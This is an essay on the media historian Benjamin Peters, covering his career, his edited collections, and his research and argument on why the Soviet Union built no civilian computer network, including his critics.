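# Benjamin Peters, media historian of Soviet cybernetics at the University of Tulsa

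## Education, university posts and edited books

Benjamin Peters is an American media historian who chairs the department of media studies at the University of Tulsa, in Oklahoma. He studies how means of communication, including computers, arose and changed the societies that used them, and he writes mostly about the Soviet Union. His best-known book, *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), is a history of the failed Soviet attempts to build a civilian computer network. He has also edited two collections of essays on computing, *Digital Keywords* (2016) and, with three colleagues, *Your Computer Is on Fire* (2021).

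Much of this work goes back to cybernetics, the study of communication, control and feedback in machines, organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the word in 1947 from the Greek for "steersman", although Peters (2008) points out in *Betrothal and Betrayal* that it was already in use in the nineteenth century. The field's central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the result of its last action and corrects the next one, as a thermostat does with a boiler.

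ARPANET, the research network that the internet grew out of, was funded by the US Defense Department. It went online in 1969, at first linking a handful of universities and research institutes.

OGAS, the All-State Automated System, was Viktor Glushkov's plan for a computer network to manage the Soviet economy. Soviet cyberneticists drew it up in the early 1960s. In the introduction to his book, Peters describes its mission as "saving the entire command economy by a computer network". OGAS was the most ambitious of several such projects between 1959 and 1989, none of which succeeded.

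### Training

According to his curriculum vitae (Peters, 2025), Peters took his first degree at Brigham Young University in 2004, in international studies with Slavic literature and language, and a master's at Stanford in 2005, in Russian, East European and Eurasian studies. At Stanford he took a graduate seminar on computers, ideology and American culture since the Second World War, taught by Fred Turner, a historian of American digital culture. In the prologue to *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters (2016) says that his interest in the international sources of the information age first took shape in that seminar. His Russian equipped him to study developments outside the United States.

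He finished a doctorate in communications at Columbia in 2010. Columbia's Harriman Institute, a centre for Russian and East European studies, gave him a junior fellowship from 2007 to 2010 and shorter ones in Russian legal studies and in Ukrainian studies. His early conference papers covered subjects as varied as copyright in Ukraine and Russia, the printing press under the tsars, and Google as a gatekeeper in the controversy over the Muhammad cartoons. In 2007 he became interested in why there had been no Soviet internet, and he soon went to Moscow to research the question in archives. In *Essay of the Day*, the P2P Foundation introduces his paper "Why the Soviet Internet Failed" as the preliminary findings of a dissertation chapter. The book came out in 2016.

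Two journal articles from Peters's student years anticipate his later work. The first, from 2008, traces the Soviet translation of Wiener's cybernetics. "And Lead Us Not into Thinking the New Is New", from 2009, makes a bibliographic case for a history of new media. Its title could also describe the approach of both books he later edited.

### Tulsa, Yale and the visiting fellowships

Tulsa hired him in 2011 as an assistant professor of communication and promoted him to associate professor in 2017. In 2019 he became Hazel Rogers Chair and head of the department, where he led a curriculum revision and the name change from Communication to Media Studies. His headship was interrupted when he went on leave for the 2022–23 academic year. Brewin (2026), who had run the department before him, lists a second term as chair from September 2022 to January 2024.

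He joined the university's School of Cyber Studies as affiliated faculty in 2021. By March 2026, his university profile, *Ben Peters, Ph.D*, listed him as Associate Professor of Cyber Studies alongside his two titles in media studies. The profile does not mention his role as interim chair of film studies, which he took up in 2025.

For years Peters taught an honours seminar called "Cyber Culture since 1945". Since 2022 he has taught "Cyber & Society", an elective for media students and a requirement for the university's cyber security majors. He added a course on artificial intelligence in the autumn of 2024. In 2023 the university gave him its career award for outstanding teaching.

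Peters lists a fellowship at the Information Society Project, a centre at Yale Law School that studies law, technology and society. He was a visiting fellow there from 2007 to 2011, mostly while a doctoral student at Columbia, and has been an affiliated fellow since 2015. The podcaster Paris Marx, in *Why the Soviet Union Didn’t Build the Internet*, introduces him as "affiliated faculty at Yale Law School", which could be mistaken for a professorship.

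The fellowship gave him a circle of people to argue with. From 2007 to 2010 he helped run a monthly working group of internet scholars from Harvard, MIT and Yale, and in October 2008 he tried out "Why the Soviet Internet Failed" on its members at Harvard. He presented the book project at one of the Yale centre's lunch talks in March 2015. In April 2016 he gave a plenary keynote at the centre's conference "Unlocking the Black Box", on how to hold algorithms to account in the professions. In cybernetics a black box is a device studied only through its inputs and outputs, but in debates about algorithms the phrase had become a complaint about secrecy. Peters took the opposite side from the conference's title in his talk, "In Defense of Black Boxes".

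Peters has held visiting posts at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem (2010–11 and 2012–13), Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2014–15), Leuphana University in Lüneburg (2017 and 2019) and RWTH Aachen (2022–23). The University of Siegen's entry for him, *Peters, Benjamin, Prof., Ph.D*, lists him as a Mercator Fellow, a post he took up in 2024.

### *Digital Keywords*

Peters edited *Digital Keywords* (2016), which is openly modelled on *Keywords* (1976), a set of short essays by the Welsh critic Raymond Williams on words such as "culture" and "democracy". Williams traced how the meanings of these words had changed along with the society that used them. *Digital Keywords* contains 25 essays by 25 scholars, including Tarleton Gillespie on "algorithm", Gabriella Coleman on "hacker" and Limor Shifman on "meme". Three of the entries, "community", "culture" and "democracy", cover words that Williams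 had also written about. Peters's own essay, on "digital", ends with a list of related entries in Williams, including "bureaucracy" and "mechanical".

The book came out of a workshop that Peters held at Tulsa in October 2014. Announcing the book on the scholarly blog *Culture Digitally*, Peters (2016) adds that the conversation had begun two years earlier with the blog's readers. Some of it also began in his teaching at Tulsa, where Hope Forsyth, who wrote the entry on "forum", and Steven Schrag, who wrote "memory", had done independent study with him.

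Peters builds on Williams by stressing function. He defines a keyword as "a socially significant word that does socially significant work", and his introduction sorts the 25 words by the kind of work they do, using the parts of a sentence. Some are subjects, which act, such as "algorithm" and "prototype", although most people would think of them as things. Others are objects, verbs or prepositions. The prepositions, such as "culture" and "event", supply the surroundings in which the other words operate. In *Keyword Up!*, a review of this book and a similar one for political radicals, Bratich (2018) found the prepositions an uneasy fit at first and then especially thought-provoking.

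Peters files "digital" and "analog" under verbs, and his own entry, *Digital* (2016), explains why. He begins with the Latin *digitus*, a finger or toe, and takes the etymology literally, arguing that digital media count, point and manipulate as fingers do.

Digital technology is best known for counting. In 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that one can turn any signal into digital form by setting a threshold and writing one for values at or above it and zero for values below it. The conversion loses some information, but a machine can then copy and compute the symbols exactly. Peters thinks the success of this method has led people to suppose that the whole world is fundamentally countable, and that enough computing power will one day put every bit of it to use at once. He calls this the promise of a digital "singularity", a term he traces to Stanislaw Ulam in 1958.

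Peters argues that total convergence is impossible in principle because no amount of exact counting can close the gap between the record and the world. He borrows from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom an index is a sign that points to its object through a natural connection but is distinct from it, as smoke is from fire. Pointing is always approximate and leaves something out. A weather vane, for example, reduces a whole field of moving air to one direction. A number in a computer also has to point at something before it means anything, so "five" states a fact about the world only when it counts something, such as apples. Claude Shannon conceded as much when he founded information theory in 1948, since he set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem.

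The same reasoning rules out the popular contrast between digital and analog. In *Keywords*, a short companion post, Peters (2016) calls this contrast simply wrong. A phonograph turns sound into a continuous groove, and a digital recorder turns it into numbers. Both approximate the sound, and neither is the reverse of the other.

Peters's argument works well against the idea of a perfect digital copy of the world, but it is much weaker against the singularity as Ulam meant it, which Peters himself describes as a technologically driven break in human history. Such a break needs no perfect copy, since an imperfect model can still have large effects, as when a hurricane forecast leads a city to evacuate. Peters also relies too heavily on Gödel, whose theorems, he writes, show that no computational system can be both complete and consistent. Gödel proved the narrower result that any consistent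 formal system with mechanically checkable axioms that can express enough arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor refute. Some weaker systems are both complete and consistent, and none of this bears on how closely a map can match the land.

The last third of the essay, on manipulation, is hard to reconcile with the reassurance in the middle. Peters cites a US terrorist watch list that had grown to more than 875,000 people by 2013, nearly all of whom he thinks were false positives. He also cites a study that found telephone metadata alone reveals a great deal about private lives. These records are imperfect indexes, as his theory requires, but they still do harm, sometimes because they are imperfect. His real worry is that states and companies are concentrating this power in few hands, and that worry doesn't depend on his discussion of the singularity.

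Bratich's review is warm, though he regrets a few missing words ("file", "download", "property", "affordance") and wishes for an online map of the words that readers could redraw. Peters had already gone part of the way. The book's appendix lists more than two hundred further candidate words, and on publication he invited readers to add more to a public list by hashtag or web form.

### *Your Computer Is on Fire*

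Peters edited the second collection, *Your Computer Is on Fire* (2021), with the historians Thomas Mullaney, Mar Hicks and Kavita Philip. It is meant to alarm readers, whereas *Digital Keywords* encourages them to consider words carefully. The four editors met at Stanford in February 2018 for a workshop with the book's title, where Peters spoke on how "Networks Disobey Their Designers". In his acknowledgments, Mullaney credits two Stanford conferences and a third at the Computer History Museum. The other Stanford meeting was very likely "Shift CTRL" in May 2016, which had a nearly identical subtitle and where Peters also spoke. By autumn 2020, some months before MIT Press released the book, Peters was teaching a senior seminar of the same name at Tulsa.

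The volume has sixteen chapters between two introductions and two afterwords, and each editor wrote one chapter and one of the framing pieces. Its shared thesis is that computing is neither immaterial nor neutral. In his introduction, Mullaney explains this through three senses of "fire". First, computers burn energy, with data centres alone using more than 2 percent of the world's supply, and they consume the labour of miners, cable layers and content moderators whom users never see. Second, they are an emergency, because the biases of the people who build a system pass into its code, where they are harder to see and fight than they were in open politics. Third, fire spreads in directions that are hard to predict. New Books Network's *Your Computer Is on Fire*, an introduction to an interview about the book, draws the political conclusion that technologies that centralise power tend to weaken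 democracy.

Peters's chapter, "A Network Is Not a Network", applies the thesis to his own specialty. It compares ARPANET and OGAS with Cybersyn, the network that the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's government in Chile. In *Burn It All*, a review for the online edition of the journal *boundary 2*, Zachary Loeb picks out the chapter's claims that the history of any network has to begin with the history of the world around it, and that networks grew by becoming embedded in existing hierarchies of power rather than by bypassing them, as much internet folklore has it.

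The comparison is a fair test because the three projects shared some intellectual ancestry. In an interview with the blog CaMP Anthropology, Peters traces analogies between brains and computer networks from post-war cybernetics into all three countries. He follows them through Warren McCulloch to Paul Baran's distributed network design at the RAND Corporation, through Beer to Chile, and through Glushkov to OGAS. If similar ideas led to such different outcomes, the ideas alone cannot explain the outcomes, and the surrounding institutions are the obvious place to look. But three cases cannot settle the matter, because the countries also differed in wealth, equipment and how long their governments lasted (a coup ended Allende's in 1973), and any of these might explain part of the result.

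Critics have reviewed the book favourably. Maceviciute (2022), in *Your computer is on fire*, praises its prose as almost free of jargon and reports that her family were arguing over who should read it next. The business magazine *Strategy + Business* named it the best book of 2021 on business technology, although it attacks Silicon Valley. Loeb, then a doctoral student writing a dissertation on the Y2K computer problem, is also almost entirely positive, and his reservations are about the times. He notes that the same press published *The Computer Age* in 1979, an optimistic collection that gave the critic Joseph Weizenbaum one chapter and followed it with two rebuttals. Weizenbaum's side now has a whole volume, after decades in which few people listened to it.

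Loeb especially likes the book's refusal to hedge, which a less friendly reviewer might have criticised. Mullaney argues that scholars have softened their claims for too long with phrases such as "can be thought of as", and he presents each chapter title as a plain statement of fact, such as that the cloud is a factory or that your AI is a human. Harrison, in another favourable review, *Your Computer Is On Fire*, accordingly reads the essays as a series of theses. Several of the titles fail as statements of fact. "Your AI Is a Human" introduces a chapter about the people whose hidden labour supports many supposedly automatic services, which is a true and important point but much narrower than the title. "A Network Is Not a Network" is a contradiction until somebody interprets it, although the titles were meant to need no interpretation. In her afterword, Philip commends the book for preferring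 "complex, contradictory, contingent explanations" to just-so stories. Going by Loeb's account, that describes the chapters better than their titles.

The book is also milder than Loeb's account of it. He admires it for not professing loyalty to computers and for going "almost gleefully" on the offensive. Yet Mullaney writes that every contributor acknowledges that these technologies are indispensable and sometimes awe-inspiring, and he hopes that students who read the book will take jobs in science and engineering and push for change from inside.

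In the afterword, Peters takes a position close to Mullaney's on this. Writing amid climate change and the Covid-19 pandemic, he rejects what he calls "Luddite self-righteousness" because he can opt out of social networks and many other people cannot. Loeb quotes the line and concludes, more darkly, that once opting out has become a privilege, what earlier critics of computing warned about has already happened. Peters is more interested in what people who cannot opt out should do next, and he ends by asking, without answering, how "we", and not merely "I", are to live now. Hicks is more practical in the introduction, telling readers to support workers, vote for regulation and protest.

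## How Russian-language sources shaped his research

Peters traces his interest in Soviet planning to a spring evening in 2001, when he was volunteering in Balakovo, a city of about 200,000 people on the Volga. From the riverbank he could see a hydroelectric dam more than a kilometre long. The city also had a nuclear power plant and, according to local rumour, had once had secret military factories. In the prologue to *How Not to Network a Nation*, he recalls wondering who had decided to put so much heavy industry in such a remote place, and why.

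Six years later, Peters was rereading the references in Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman's biography of Norbert Wiener when he noticed a footnote citing a 1962 CIA report, since declassified, on a Soviet plan for a "unified information network". He had already written about Soviet cybernetics but knew nothing about any such plan, and the footnote led him to the question behind the book.

Peters spent about a year in New York reading the literature and making freedom-of-information requests before going to Moscow. His first stay in the archives there was unproductive. He could read the documents but had no contacts, and he describes himself shuffling through dusty papers under a single flickering light bulb. He quotes the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's quip that the first thing a visitor needs to know about Russia is that it has no phone books.

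In 2008, while tracing references to Glushkov and the economist Nikolai Fedorenko, Peters began to correspond with Slava Gerovitch, a historian of science at MIT who wrote the main English-language history of Soviet cybernetics. Gerovitch emailed him a draft of "InterNyet", an article on why the Soviet Union never built a nationwide computer network. Peters says "InterNyet" became the basis for his book, although the two men explain the failure differently. Gerovitch also put him in touch with people in Kyiv, where Glushkov had run the Institute of Cybernetics.

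Those introductions led to dozens of interviews and to out-of-the-way collections, including stacks of papers in the closet of an abandoned office. In Kyiv he found papers from Cybertonia, an imaginary country that young cyberneticists there had invented for fun. Vera Glushkova, Glushkov's daughter, was especially helpful. After the book won a prize in Slavic studies, Peters told Hutchings in *An Interview with Benjamin Peters* that it "owes volumes" to her and Gerovitch. He added that informal relations characterise both the book's method and its argument.

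He meant this as a tribute, but it also points to a weakness. Peters argues that informal ties and rivalries shaped the Soviet economy more than its official hierarchy did. He was likely to find that idea persuasive, because he had got nowhere through official channels and then a long way through friends of friends. His contacts also led him towards Glushkov's circle. Glushkov's daughter has her own reasons to think well of her father's plan, and people in the ministries that dealt with him might have remembered events differently. Peters told Hutchings that his rule was to "trust but verify", which is sensible, but a conversation about events forty years earlier is hard to verify. Papers from a closet are also harder for the next historian to find than a numbered file in a state archive.

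### Wiener in Russian

Peters was reading Soviet cybernetics in Russian before he did any of this fieldwork. His curriculum vitae lists a June 2006 talk in Dresden on the Soviet translation of Wiener (Peters, 2025). The talk grew into "Betrothal and Betrayal" (2008). Peters uses "translation" mainly to mean the way Soviet institutions took in Wiener's ideas, and only secondarily the rendering of his words into Russian.

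The article centres on two essays published side by side in the summer of 1955 in *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy), a leading Soviet journal. They were the first in the Soviet academic press to treat cybernetics favourably. Five years earlier, a literary newspaper had counted Wiener among the "charlatans and obscurantists" whom capitalists passed off as scientists, and in 1954 a Soviet dictionary of philosophy still called cybernetics a reactionary pseudoscience.

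Three mathematicians with military connections, Sergei Sobolev, Anatoly Kitov and Aleksei Lyapunov, wrote the first essay. They kept most of Wiener's ideas but changed his vocabulary. They replaced his "feedback mechanism" with "the theory of feedback" and used the word "theory" six times in a single definition of cybernetics. Peters, who takes the comparison of terms from Gerovitch, explains that Soviet thinkers associated theory with scientific truth and contrasted it with American pragmatism, so the new wording made an American science sound Soviet.

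The best example in the article is the one line that the mathematicians quoted from Wiener, because its meaning changed in Russian although its words hardly did. Wiener had written that information is neither matter nor energy, and that no materialism that fails to admit this can survive today. To an American reader this was a remark about physics and philosophy. In a Soviet journal "materialism" meant the official doctrine of the state, so to Marxists the line meant that they needed cybernetics.

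Another, weaker example is the essay's mention of Wiener's fear that robots would replace ordinary workers. Peters points out that the Russian for "worker", *rabotnik*, has almost the same root as "robot". An English reader would miss the similarity, but the authors may not have intended it, since both are everyday words.

Peters concludes that what English speakers know about cybernetics suffers from "English-language centrism". He also suggests that Wiener's ideas suited the Soviet Union because the state already worked in similar ways, with central control from Moscow and censorship as a kind of noise reduction. Four years later, he admitted that such analogies come too easily, noting that Western observers had also found feedback to be central to liberal democracy and that "one need only look to find something cybernetic".

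The article also gets some dates wrong. It places the start of ARPANET in 1964, five years too early, and attaches significance to the coincidence with Wiener's death that year. It dates the word "robot" to 1927, seven years after Karel Čapek published the play that introduced it.

### Cybernetics as ordinary Soviet history

In *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, Peters (2012) places the same two essays in a longer account. Gerovitch had divided the field's history into three periods, under Stalin, Khrushchev and Brezhnev. Peters splits the middle period and describes four overlapping steps, in which Soviet science rejected cybernetics, rehabilitated it, adopted it and adapted it to the needs of the state. He argues that each step followed a pattern already familiar from Soviet history.

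The Soviet rejection of cybernetics lasted until about 1954. Peters knows of no direct evidence that Stalin took part in the campaign, which resembled other campaigns of the time against genetics, relativity and a theory of chemical bonding. Its authors were hostile to America and knew little about cybernetics. Some of them seemed tired of the campaign, and the Soviet information theorist Ilia Novik later wrote that cybernetics had emerged as "a normal pseudo-science".

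The rehabilitation of cybernetics began with Kitov, who in 1952 found a copy of Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the secret library of a military design bureau. He drafted an article at the urging of Lyapunov, his former teacher, and they visited Sobolev at his dacha to ask him to lend his name to it. Sobolev's name carried weight because he had helped to build the Soviet atomic bomb. The editors of *Voprosy filosofii* agreed to publish the article if the Communist Party gave permission. Party officials told the three men to prepare for publication by giving public lectures, which took up 1953 and 1954. In the published essay, they turned the usual accusation against their critics by suggesting that Western reactionaries might have surrounded cybernetics with bad philosophy on purpose, to put Soviet scientists off a useful field.

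The Soviet state began adopting cybernetics in 1959, when it set up a Council for Cybernetics. In 1961 Khrushchev recommended cybernetics to a Party congress for planning, accounting and management. The field then grew to include agricultural, legal and geological branches. By the time Brezhnev took power in 1964, it covered so much of Soviet science that it could hardly threaten the mainstream. Hopes of using it for reform faded, and "informatics" replaced it in the 1980s.

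The Russian sources are most useful for the early 1960s. Leading Soviet cyberneticists could not agree then on what "cybernetics" meant, even as American intelligence analysts were warning the Kennedy administration about a unified Soviet cybernetics. Andrei Kolmogorov wanted to base the field on information, and Lyapunov wanted to base it on set theory. After putting a letter in the wrong envelope, the geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky told Lyapunov that the mix-up was "a complete cybernetics". Peters thinks the joke may fairly describe the whole enterprise.

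The article's notes cite Soviet books and journals, a CIA memorandum and, often, Gerovitch, the source of many of the Russian quotations, but the article does not draw on the archives. The story of the secret library relies heavily on an interview Kitov gave in 1996, more than forty years after the event, with a headline calling him the man who had brought cybernetics out of that library. Peters is careful with some of this material, saying that nobody knows how much of the essay Sobolev wrote and offering two possible reasons why the editors accepted it.

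Peters is less careful with Ernest Kolman, the Stalinist philosopher who wrote the second essay of 1955. Kolman placed Wiener at Columbia instead of MIT, and Peters repeated this in 2008 without comment. Peters corrected the error in 2012. He suspected that Kolman had made it on purpose to improve the image of Columbia, whose Russian studies centre had been a target of Senator McCarthy, but a simple mistake seems more likely.

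The larger difficulty is that Peters calls the attack on cybernetics, its revival and its decline all "normal", so it is hard to say what an abnormal history would have looked like. The claim does have some content, because he compares cybernetics with the many Russian technologies that began well and then stagnated, and he names the space industry as an exception. But cybernetics had absorbed most of Soviet science, so it was bound to share the fortunes of Soviet science as a whole.

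### Is there a Russian media theory?

After the book, Peters asked why scholars routinely speak of German, French or Canadian media theory but not of Russian media theory, given how much Russian writers had to say about art and technique. In *Russian Media Theory*, Peters (2022) answers that, strictly speaking, there is none. He also doubts that there should be, because the recognised national schools all belong to present or former empires and he does not want to add another. He proposes instead to look for many theories in any relevant work that has passed through the Cyrillic script.

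Part of his case for the plural is that Russian has no single word for "media". The borrowed word *media* has spread since the Soviet collapse. The older term for the mass media is *sredstva massovoi informatsii*, "the means of mass information". *Posrednik* means an intermediary, such as an agent in a legal or financial deal. *Priyom*, which the critic Viktor Shklovsky used in his essay "Art as Technique", means a device or technique.

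Peters gives most weight to the word *sredstva*, "means". Marxists used the same word for the means of production, so the Russian name for the press and broadcasting suggests political economy in a way that the English "the media" does not. The word is also related to *sreda*, "environment". His father, the media theorist John Durham Peters, had argued in *The Marvelous Clouds* (2015) that media are environments people live in as well as channels for sending messages, and Peters takes the connection between the two Russian words as support for this view.

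The point about the means of production is a real gain from reading in Russian, although a shared root can only suggest an idea, not show that it is true. The point about environments is less new, because the English word "medium" already covers a middle, a means and a surrounding substance, such as the one in which biologists grow bacteria.

Peters is more convincing when he argues that Western scholars tend to treat Russia as an exception, using Russian cases as cautionary tales and then leaving them out of the main story. He admits that the title of *How Not to Network a Nation* at first suggests another such cautionary tale, although he meant it to apply to the United States as well.

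He has also become less attached to the word "Russian". His first article on the subject, in 2020, was titled "Where in the World is Russian Media Theory?", and in April 2024 he gave a talk at Cambridge under the same title, with "Slavonic" in place of "Russian". The war in Ukraine may have influenced the change, but so may his host, a department of Slavonic studies. Peters lists an anthology in preparation, tentatively titled *Slavic Media Theory*.

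### Hackers, Telegram and the war

His other long-running project, on the figure of the Russian hacker, uses very different sources, including news coverage, film, television and the careers of real programmers. He has worked on it since at least 2019 with Marijeta Bozovic, a professor of Slavic literature at Yale whom he met when both were doctoral students at Columbia. In a 2020 interview, he told Olga Dovbysh that the label is misleading because the people it describes are mostly IT professionals, belong to networks that cross borders, and do much of their work in particular physical places, not online. In March 2022, he and Bozovic gave a talk on Telegram channels and cybercriminal forums.

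Bozovic and Peters used this kind of evidence in *The Internet Runs Faster at Night*, a January 2022 article about the Cyber Partisans, a group trying to bring down the Belarusian ruler Alexander Lukashenka. With the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman, they had interviewed three of the group's representatives at an online event. The representatives stayed anonymous and typed their answers through an encrypted service. They described themselves as former IT workers, not career hackers, and said they had no money or technical help from any foreign power. The group claimed to hold 5.3 million records of tapped phone calls and the country's entire passport database.

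Nobody could question these witnesses the way Peters could question a retired engineer in Kyiv, and they were seeking publicity. Bozovic and Peters usually present the group's statements as claims, but they report as a discovery, without saying who checked it, that the government had understated Covid deaths by a factor of at least fifteen. They are also openly charmed by the group's faith in the internet, which is surprising because Peters was an editor of *Your Computer Is on Fire*. The case supports what Peters told Dovbysh about IT professionals, but it is weaker evidence about Russians because the group is Belarusian.

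The book from this project, *Imagining Russian Hackers*, was under contract with the University of Chicago Press in March 2025. It does not seem to have come out yet, as the Harriman Institute still described it as Bozovic's "current project" in August 2026.

A month after the two finished their article on Belarus, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, putting the two cities where Peters had done his fieldwork on opposite sides of a war. Peters marks one of his articles, intended for the journal *Logos*, as "Delayed due to War". Research inside Russia has also become scarce. In her foreword to *Digital Authoritarianism in the Making* (2025), Sandra Braman quotes the editors, who expect that their book may be one of the last for a while to collect original ethnographies from the country. Peters can still read Telegram from Tulsa, but the interviews in Kyiv would be difficult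 to repeat even in peacetime, because anyone who worked on Soviet networks in the early 1960s was already near or past retirement age when he began.

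## Why the Soviet Union built no civilian internet: his argument and its critics

Peters drew on papers and interviews from Moscow and Kyiv for *How Not to Network a Nation*, in which he tries to explain why a country that excelled at mathematics, rocketry and nuclear power built nothing comparable to ARPANET. In the introduction, he argues that ARPANET took shape through well-managed state subsidies and collaborative research, while the Soviet projects stumbled because of unregulated competition among self-interested institutions and officials. He sums this up in a line that readers still quote: "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." He calls the institutional conditions the primary reason for the failure, which leaves room for others, and says he will both develop and complicate the slogan.

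### Kitov's letters

Anatoly Kitov, the army engineer who had found Wiener's book in a secret library, made the first Soviet proposal for a national computer network for civilian use. Peters writes in the abstract of his 2009 draft, "Why the Soviet Internet Failed", that Kitov appears to have been the first anywhere to propose one.

Kitov wrote to Khrushchev in 1959, suggesting that electronic calculating machines could automate administration and the running of the economy. Khrushchev never saw the letter, though it reached Brezhnev. Kitov then wrote a second one, which reached no Soviet leader. According to Catalin Mamali's summary in a 2017 review for the *International Journal of Communication*, Kitov faced a show trial, expulsion from the Party and the loss of his military post for crossing the line between the military and civilian sectors. A biography from the Plekhanov Russian University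 of Economics, *Kitov from cybernetics to digital economics* (2020), describes his 1959 plan as a single network of computer centres to serve both the state administration and the army.

The army had little reason to share its network with civilians. In the mid-1960s, economists who wanted a civilian network asked the Ministry of Defence to open the one it was building to civilian as well as military use. According to the memoirs of Nikolai Fedorenko, who ran the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow, the ministry answered that it was getting all the money it asked for and the economists were getting none, so "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

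That reply fits Peters's thesis very well, but Kitov's punishment fits it less well. When an army disciplines a colonel for going over his superiors' heads, the hierarchy is working much as its commanders intend.

### Glushkov's plan and the Politburo

Viktor Glushkov took up the idea in 1962 from his institute in Kyiv, with far larger ambitions. Peters describes three tiers of computing centres in an interview with his publisher, which the P2P Foundation reproduces. Glushkov planned one centre in Moscow, several hundred in major cities, and as many as 20,000 in factories and enterprises across the Soviet Union. Moscow would keep overall command, but any two authorised points could exchange data directly and in real time, so a factory in one republic could consult a supplier in another without going through the capital. Peters calls this structure a decentralised pyramid and says that all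 but one of the Soviet network proposals between 1959 and 1989 resembled it.

The state would still have made economic decisions by plan. According to Peters's essay *The Soviet InterNyet*, Glushkov wanted to speed up planning by using computer models to predict where supply and demand would balance. He also hoped to replace paper money with electronic receipts. Peters connects this idea, which sounds like digital banking to a modern reader, with Marx's prophecy of a communist society that has no need of hard currency. Glushkov also proposed that the state keep a dossier on every worker. According to the P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, he expected the investment of the first fifteen years to pay for itself five times over.

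The Politburo made its decision on 1 October 1970, a year after ARPANET went online, when Glushkov presented his plan in Stalin's former office in the Kremlin. Brezhnev, by then the Party leader, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, had promised their support, but both were absent. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, opposed the plan. One speaker argued for small, cheap machines with an obvious use, describing a poultry farm where a computer had reportedly increased production by turning the lights on and off and playing music when a hen laid an egg.

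Glushkov did not get the funding he wanted. Danny Yee (2017), in a review on his website, describes the outcome as between rejection and approval, and the Party congress of 1971 kept only the least threatening part, an expansion of local information systems. Factories and ministries went on to install their own computers. According to Peters, OGAS had splintered by the 1980s into unconnected, incompatible factory control systems. Mikhail Botvinnik, an engineer and former world chess champion, proposed regulating the economy with software modelled on his chess program, but had no more success than Glushkov.

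### Heterarchy at the Ministry of Finance

Peters calls the system that defeated Glushkov a "heterarchy", a word he borrows from the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the sociologist David Stark. McCulloch used it in 1945 for nervous systems whose preferences run in a circle, so that an animal chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Nobody can rank such preferences on one scale. Peters told the anthropologist Ilana Gershon that every part of a heterarchy similarly answers to several competing standards of value, and that neither a market nor a chain of command describes how the system makes decisions.

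The Ministry of Finance had to fund a wasteful economy, so better planning would have made its job easier. But OGAS came under the Central Statistical Administration, the state's statistics office, and Garbuzov saw it as a threat to his ministry. As long as the leadership managed the economy through budgets, Finance was powerful because it released the funds. If the leadership began to rely on live figures for output and stocks instead, the statistics office would gain power at Finance's expense. The benefits of better planning would also be spread across the whole country and take years to arrive, whereas Finance stood to lose influence as soon as the network began to work. Garbuzov could sincerely want a more efficient economy and still have good reason to block OGAS. The two men most likely to overrule him were absent from the meeting.

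People lower down had similar reasons to resist. The official plan often failed to deliver supplies, so factories relied on fixers known as *tolkachi*, or "pushers", to obtain them informally. An accurate network would have exposed these dealings, along with the stocks that managers kept hidden. In a declassified study of Soviet management computers, CIA analysts predicted that managers would resist integrated systems because tight integration "leaves little room for error or obfuscation". They thought that senior managers might fear losing control to the machines below them, while junior managers feared that the machines would bring more control from above. The study is useful support for Peters because it does not come from Glushkov's friends and family.

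I don't think the evidence requires the word "heterarchy", however. Departments fight over budgets in ordinary hierarchies too. To establish a heterarchy, Peters needs to show that nobody could have settled the fight, and the October meeting leaves that open, since the absence of Brezhnev and Kosygin may have decided the outcome. When Hutchings asked him how much of the failure was due to structure and how much to accident, he replied that he saw no reason why a history should be only one or the other. That is reasonable, but it does not tell us what would have happened if the two men had attended. The rocket and nuclear programmes are another difficulty for his argument, because they succeeded in the same state with many of the same rivalries. Probably the leadership wanted rockets badly enough to force its ministries to cooperate, and never wanted OGAS that much.

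### The rival explanations

Peters rejects three familiar explanations: that Soviet technology was too backward, that a regime of censors could not tolerate a network, and that the state was too rigidly hierarchical.

On technology, Peters answers in an online comment, preserved in the MetaFilter thread *.su* (2016), that the Soviet military had run computer networks since the mid-1950s. This shows that Soviet engineers knew how to connect computers, but not that Soviet industry could have equipped 20,000 centres. At the start of 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 computers, compared with 62,500 in the United States. Slava Gerovitch's essay *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), in the journal *Baltic Worlds*, reports that Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. Fedorenko's institute, founded in 1963 to design the national system, received its first machine in 1967.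 It was slow and unreliable, and the institute had to install it in a local high school. The institute's first "network" consisted of that machine and a better one in Leningrad.

The computer shortage was partly institutional, since organisations that got a computer guarded it closely, and Glushkov was planning decades ahead. Even so, backwardness explains a good deal about why the Soviet Union did not build OGAS. It explains poorly why the country built no civilian network at all, because ARPANET started with only four computers.

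Censorship is easier to dismiss as an explanation. Glushkov's network would have admitted only authorised users and given the state a file on each worker, which a censor might have welcomed. Secrecy is a more serious alternative. In *Secret Leviathan*, the economic historian Mark Harrison writes that Soviet government departments guarded secrets from one another as closely as the state guarded them from the public, and gives the example of a 1948 dispute between the interior and finance ministries. Officials who could not see one another's figures would have struggled to share a network even if they had wanted to. But this explanation is close to Peters's own, and secrecy may be one way the competing institutions he describes protected themselves.

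The sociologist Manuel Castells made the best-known case that hierarchy was the cause. He argued that a state built to control information from the top could not adapt to technologies that depend on its free movement between equals. Peters told Hutchings that Castells describes Soviet socialism in principle, but that in practice it was a heterarchy. He made the same point to Gershon, adding that even the Politburo rarely favoured total centralisation. I find this persuasive as a description of Soviet government, but it weakens Castells's argument less than Peters suggests. Factories bargained with ministries and hid their stocks largely because the plan left them no lawful way to trade with one another. If so, the official hierarchy helped to create the informal disorder, and Castells was right about an earlier cause.

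Peters himself once gave more weight to the network's design. In his 2009 abstract, he blamed the failure partly on infighting and partly on an "untenably comprehensive and hierarchically decentralized design". By 2016, infighting had become his main explanation.

### What he adds to Gerovitch

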